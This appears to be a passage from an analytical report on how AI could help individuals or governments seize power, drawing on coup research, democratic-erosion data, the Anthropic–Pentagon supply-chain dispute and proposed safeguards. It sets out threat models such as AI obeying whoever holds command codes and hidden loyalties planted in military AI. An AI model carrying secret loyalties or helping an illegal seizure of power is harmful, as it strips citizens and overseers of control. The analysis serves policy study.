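The AI that Amodei expects could run as millions of copies, each faster and more capable than a human expert. He writes that if they follow instructions, they would be "essentially a country of mercenaries". A man with an income of $45 billion a year could employ 300,000 people at $150,000 each, if that many suitable people wanted to work for him. If an AI system could do the same work as one of them for $10,000 a year, a made-up figure, the same income would pay for 4.5 million systems, about twice the civilian workforce of the US government.

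But the federal government could buy AI workers too, and at that price its annual revenue would pay for about 520 million of them. Cheaper labour doesn't by itself change the balance between a private owner and the state, because the state still has more than a hundred times as much to spend each year. It would change if the owner adopted AI years before the government did, or kept the best systems for himself.

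Wealth in general may matter less than ownership of particular companies in determining who could use AI to gain power. Someone who made a fortune in supermarkets could rent millions of AI workers, but the company that developed them could cut him off or refuse to let its systems do certain things. The person who controlled that company would face no such limit, even if he were much poorer.

A private army of machines would be harder to get than a private workforce. Rich people no longer keep soldiers, partly because soldiers are expensive and partly because governments forbid it. A government can also send police to a factory that makes armed robots long before it has made enough for an army. A rich person's easiest way to control force would probably be to sell a government armed machines that would stop working without him, or to help elect a leader who shared control with him. Both are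 forms of capture, and in both the owner would start with a government's permission, as the East India Company did. The Company's soldiers mutinied, whereas his machines would keep obeying him unless the technology failed.

Fortunes could also grow faster than governments. Musk's fortune almost doubled in the year to December 2026, and at that rate it would exceed annual federal revenue within three years. Such growth is unlikely to continue, because much of the gain came from investors revaluing SpaceX around the time it listed its shares, and his fortune has fallen since October. A government could also tax such gains, as the United States began to tax large incomes in 1913, though a very rich person who opposed this would only need to influence enough legislators to block the bill.

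## What happens when state institutions are weakened

Institutions that are already weak would seem to make it easier for a president to escape the courts, or for an AI company's owner to make a government do as he says. Most of the evidence comes from two older ways of taking power: coups, in which soldiers or officials remove the person in charge, and erosion, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on himself.

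### What officers expect of each other

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers have opinions about the government, but they care more about being on the winning side. People on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

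Some made-up scores show how this works:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins the coup | +2 | −10 |
| Officer stays loyal | −3 | 0 |

If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) to him and loyalty is worth −3p. Joining is better when p exceeds two-thirds. Two officers with the same opinion of the president would therefore act differently if one put the chance of success at 60 per cent and the other at 70.

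This helps explain why plotters rush to the broadcasting station. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* connects Singh's argument with common knowledge, which here means that each officer has to hear that the coup has won and know that the others have heard it too. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners announced that they had replaced President Mikhail Gorbachev. But their leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and that evening the state news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from on top of a tank. The coup collapsed within three days. The Assembly's vote in Seoul may have had a similar effect, because every officer could watch it live.

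Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and he thinks this is because generals are better placed to shape what the rest of the army expects. A reviewer in Australian Outlook objects that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. If expectations decide coups, a government that people accept as legitimate can often stop one by appearing on television. But AI-run machines that obey whoever holds the command codes have no expectations to change, so a plotter who controlled enough of them could ignore the broadcast.

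### Which countries have coups

Coups are far more common in some countries than in others. *Coups and regimes* counts 17 in Sudan between 1955 and 2023 and none in South Africa since 1950. *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 to test 66 of the roughly one hundred explanations for coups that researchers have proposed.

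They start from a plotter's calculation. Suppose a coup succeeds with probability p, and is worth B to him if it succeeds and C, usually a large loss, if it fails. He attempts it when

pB + (1 − p)C

is more than he would get by leaving things alone. A large state apparatus raises B, because there is more to control, while weak political institutions raise p, because fewer people can organise resistance. The people who fear a strong state and the people who fear a weak one are each worried about a different term in this formula.

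Earlier studies of why coups happen had mostly tested one explanation alongside a few hand-picked others. Gassebner and colleagues ran over three million regressions, combining each factor with many different sets of the others, to see which held up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. The test is very strict, so they warn that a factor that fails it may still matter.

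In a 1990 study of 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. They also described a "coup trap", in which one coup makes the next more likely, partly because coups slow growth and slow growth encourages coups.

The effect of income is hard to separate from the effects of the things that usually come with it. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer argued in 2003 that a country's long-run risk of a coup depends on the strength of its civil society, whether people accept the government as legitimate, and whether it has had coups before. Dan Slater and his co-authors blame the breakdown of democracies more on weak states than on poor economies. The protection that democracy gives is also disputed, because Curtis Bell found that democracy affects whether coups succeed more than whether anyone attempts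 them.

Overall, this research supports the view that weak institutions make a sudden seizure of power more likely. But most of the cases come from poor countries with a history of coups, and the countries that lead in AI look very different.

Researchers generally count a coup only if someone tries to unseat the sitting executive. That definition also excludes what may be the most important case, the self-coup, in which a leader already in office tries to escape its limits, as Yoon did. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright estimate that more than four in five self-coups since the Second World War have succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A president already controls the command codes and the broadcasting stations, and people are used to obeying him, so officers have good reason to expect him to win.

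### The cost of dividing an army

Rulers who fear coups often split their forces so that no commander can act alone. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes the methods used in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave sensitive commands to relatives or members of their own sect, built a second army to watch the first, and set up several security agencies that spied on each other.

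Keeping military units from communicating with each other and choosing generals for loyalty can protect a ruler but weaken the state. The units can't easily fight together, and the generals may be bad at their jobs. During the Iran-Iraq War, for example, Saddam Hussein gave his commanders more freedom after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. Two years later, a more effective Iraqi army took it back.

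In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin tested how well such counterweights work, using data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers with counterweights, but counterweights did little to discourage attempts. Setting up a new one could provoke a coup, because the army saw a rival for its money and status. Counterweights can also turn a failed coup into a civil war. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a militia, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 it helped the army remove him, and since April 2023 the two have fought a war that has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

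Established democracies mostly avoid these problems because their officers expect one another to obey the constitution. But a leader who promotes officers for personal loyalty weakens that expectation, and he may do so without breaking any law.

### How elected leaders weaken institutions

Most democracies that have failed in recent decades did so slowly, under leaders who had won elections. The V-Dem Institute tracks such declines by asking thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of questions. It combines many of the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive.

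*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Governments censored the media more in 73 per cent of the 44 and repressed civil society groups more in 68 per cent, up from 49 per cent a year earlier. About half undermined elections or weakened checks and balances.

An earlier V-Dem working paper, *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, found that the checks from courts and legislatures usually weaken first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. That order makes sense for a leader who wants to stay popular, since few voters notice when a committee loses the power to demand documents. By the time elections become unfair, most of the people who could have objected have already lost their positions.

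Of the 44 countries on the list, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. This probably overstates the danger, because countries that recover drop off the list. On the other hand, eight of the 13 that remain democracies joined the list only recently and may still break down.

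A better way to measure reversal is to follow every episode of autocratization to its end. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and four co-authors, does this and finds that 52 per cent of episodes since 1900 turned into recoveries, as did 73 per cent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten recoveries brought democracy back to at least its previous level. But recovery can take a long time, and some of the countries became autocracies before they recovered.

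Ten democratic recoveries are now under way. In five of them, including Brazil and Poland, voters or courts stopped the decline before democracy broke down. Poland's voters replaced their government in 2023, but the new government has struggled to undo some of the earlier changes, and the country still scores below its 2015 level. Zambia recovered after an election in 2021 but has since slipped back. Erosion seems much easier to stop while elections still work, which may be a reason to worry about any technology that speeds it up.

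### What the United States cut and what it kept

The United States' score on the index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank fell from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone. Since 2000, only six countries have fallen further in a single year, each after a coup or self-coup. According to Nord and colleagues, a decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about ten in India.

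Legislative constraints changed the most, falling from 0.86 to 0.61. President Donald Trump's party controlled Congress, which passed 49 laws in 2025, most of them minor, while he signed 225 executive orders. Judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that expert scores may have fallen because the experts became gloomier, since more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little worldwide decline over the past decade. The American score also contains no new information about elections, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. Since then, the president's party has lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which shows that voters could still remove people he wanted to keep. V-Dem will take this into account in its next report.

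A single score also hides the difference between cutting what a state can do and removing what restrains its rulers. The Trump administration did both, and it also added to some kinds of capacity:

| Change | State capacity | Constraints on rulers |
|---|---|---|
| The tax authority loses about a quarter of its staff | Lower, especially for complicated audits | Little direct effect |
| The immigration agency doubles its officers | Higher | Little direct effect |
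| The president dismisses inspectors general | Slightly lower, since they also find waste | Lower |
| About 50,000 policy officials become easier to dismiss | Disputed | Lower |
| The Supreme Court rules against emergency tariffs | Little direct effect | Working |

The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, says about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. The National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the tax authority, reported that the tax authority's workforce had fallen from about 102,000 to 76,000 by mid-2025. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that nearly a third of revenue agents, who do the complicated audits, had left or agreed to leave. The government also closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped agencies build and buy software.

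Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had grown from 10,000 officers to 22,000. The American state has therefore become better at detaining people and worse at auditing rich people and companies. Budgets caused this change, but uneven adoption of AI could have the same result.

Legal limits on a government's power depend partly on what courts order when those limits are broken. Within days of taking office, Trump dismissed inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside departments, at about 17 agencies. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She still declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

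A 1935 Supreme Court ruling gave members of independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), some protection from dismissal. In 2025 the Court let Trump remove several of them, including a Democratic member of the FTC, while their cases continued. But in February 2026 it ruled against tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and he replaced them with a 10 per cent global tariff under a different law. Courts also blocked his orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. These rulings do constrain the administration, but each dealt with one action after it had happened, and an administration can act faster than the courts.

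### Democratic control or control by one person

The Trump administration says it is restoring democracy. It argues that the constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters can remove, and that voters have no such control over a career official who delays his policies or an agency head he isn't allowed to dismiss. In a February 2025 executive order, Trump argued that independent agencies used great power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the public. The rule that made about 50,000 policy jobs less secure is based on the same reasoning. Trump had also promised many of these changes before he won.

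This argument is serious because a civil service that no election can influence would also concentrate power. Many people who dislike Trump would object if officials blocked a president they had voted for. American presidents already appoint about 4,000 people, far more than most European leaders, and the country has remained a democracy.

Critics reply that officials swear an oath to the constitution, and that rules protect them from political dismissal so that they can give honest advice. These rules date back to 1883, and Congress and presidents gradually extended them to most federal jobs. Someone who can lose her job for an unwelcome answer is less likely to say that an order is illegal. In Seoul, the legal director and her colleagues objected to the seizure of the election servers, but objecting would have taken more courage if Yoon could have dismissed them that evening.

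The administration's case seems strongest for officials who make policy and weakest for inspectors. Inspectors general find out what a president's departments are doing and tell Congress, which voters also elect, but they can't block his programme. Removing them makes the departments more obedient to the president and harder for Congress to supervise. A simple test is whether a change helps voters learn what the government has done. Dismissing a reluctant policy adviser might pass this test, but dismissing an auditor rarely would.

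### Anthropic and the Department of War

The first large dispute over whether an AI supplier can restrain a government took place under these conditions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

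When the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026, which allowed it to stop its contractors from using Claude in military work. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court, and the results conflicted.

In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws and issued a permanent injunction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the government's decision invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

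In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case is about an "adversary" who might compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one. The majority thought the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The department had skipped steps that the law requires before such an order, but the judges treated this as a harmless error.

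Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes how little the government had to prove. The judges asked only whether its decision was reasonable, and read unclear wording in its favour because national security was involved. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the order remained in force.

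The department has a good case in one respect, since nobody elected Anthropic and it is hard to see why a company should decide which lawful operations a democracy may carry out. But until a court rules otherwise, an operation counts as lawful if the department's own lawyers think it is, and courts rarely learn of a secret programme in time to stop it. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power.

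The ruling also makes it harder to rely on AI refusing to help with a coup. If a government can treat a model's tendency to refuse as a security risk, it may lawfully exclude the systems that would resist an illegal order. A court might treat the refusal of a clearly illegal order differently, but the department could remove the supplier long before giving such an order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a power usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

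Competition didn't help Anthropic either. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department in February, within hours of the breakdown. When the government has several suppliers, no single company can dictate terms to it, but one company's refusal also achieves very little.

### Which checks on AI could be enforced

Governments and companies tried several other ways to control AI in 2026, with very different legal force:

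| Check | Whom it restrains | Whether anyone could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract terms | The Department of War | Only by refusing the work |
| California court's injunction | The Department of War | Yes, but it covers only one of the two laws |
| Supply chain order | Anthropic and military contractors | Yes, through contracts |
| White House accord | Six AI and chip companies | No |
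| FTC inquiry | AI companies | Yes, through demands for documents and lawsuits |
| California and New York laws | Developers of the most advanced AI | Yes, through fines |
| EU's AI Act | Companies that sell general-purpose AI in the EU | Yes, through fines and orders to withdraw a model |

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would choose someone to oversee it, and in early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A capable overseer might learn a lot about the companies but couldn't restrain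 the president who appointed him.

The FTC inquiry has much more legal force. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can demand internal documents and sue companies that mislead the public. But the president's ability to remove commissioners makes the inquiry less independent than it would once have been. Companies might expect gentler treatment if they are on good terms with him and harsher treatment if they have refused him something. Even if the agency treated them all alike, that expectation could affect how they behave.

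California's AI law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report dangerous incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. State laws provide a check that doesn't depend on the president, which may be why he objects to them. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

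The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order a company to make a model safer or take it off the European market. An American president can't dismiss its officials but can threaten tariffs. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it could not have helped in the dispute over Claude.

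Almost all the enforceable checls let a government control a company. They would be useful against an executive who secretly trained models to serve him, if the government had enough staff to detect it. Only the courts enforced any limits on the American government, and they disagreed with each other. From January 2027, the new Congress will be able to demand documents and withhold funding. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so new limits on how the president's government uses AI will probably require his agreement.

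### What the proposed safeguards need

Most proposals to prevent AI-enabled coups are meant to recreate the obstacles that plotters faced when they depended on human helpers. They differ in whether they need a capable state or a constrained one.

One proposal would require several people to authorise any grave action, such as sending armed machines into a city. Suppose each of three people would wrongly approve an illegal order one time in ten. If they decide independently, all three approve it one time in a thousand. If the president chose all three for their loyalty and can dismiss them, the chance may be much closer to one in ten, or higher. American crews must work in pairs to launch a nuclear missile, which stops a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch on his own authority. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on institutional constraints, because software can require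 three approvals but a legislature or constitution has to decide who gives them.

A second idea is AI that follows the law even when its user tells it not to. Forethought wants developers to write this into their models' rules, along with a refusal to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Such AI would be most useful in an obvious coup, where it could refuse an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament. It would do much less against the erosion of institutions, because elected leaders often change the law first. Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority to write a new Hungarian constitution in 2011, and a law-following system would have helped to carry it out. How well such AI works as a safeguard therefore depends on the courts and legislature that decide what the law is.

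Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, which would make it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty in the whole army, and preventing any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers resembles the divided forces that Quinlivan and De Bruin studied, and it could have the same drawbacks, since systems from different companies may work badly together. A government would need skilled staff to combine the systems safely and rules against awarding contracts for loyalty. Without those rules, a president could choose suppliers who all wanted to please him.

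Outside audits need both kinds of institutional strength. Auditors need expertise and access that a company may not want to give them. Forethought adds that security inside the company should hold even against its senior executives. Even an expert auditor may be of little use if the company or the president can dismiss them, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed. It would help if bodies such as Congress, the states and foreign regulators could each appoint their own auditors.

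Compulsory diffusion would force technology leaders to share what they have. Buterin mentions the European rule that made phone companies adopt a common charger, and bans on contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. A stronger precedent is from 1956, when the American government made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents for free. Later research found that this increased innovation, mainly by young and small companies in other industries. A government needs a lot of capacity to impose such a rule on a rich company that will fight it in court, and enough independence from the company to want to impose it.

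Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. It thinks he couldn't remove all of them alone, citing government oversight and terms of service enforced by the technology itself. The Anthropic case weakens the second example, because a government that can't change a supplier's terms can drop the supplier. Diffusion is harder to reverse, because a later president can dismiss an auditor or appoint new people to hold the keys but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For the same reason, nobody could take the model back if it turned out to help people build weapons.
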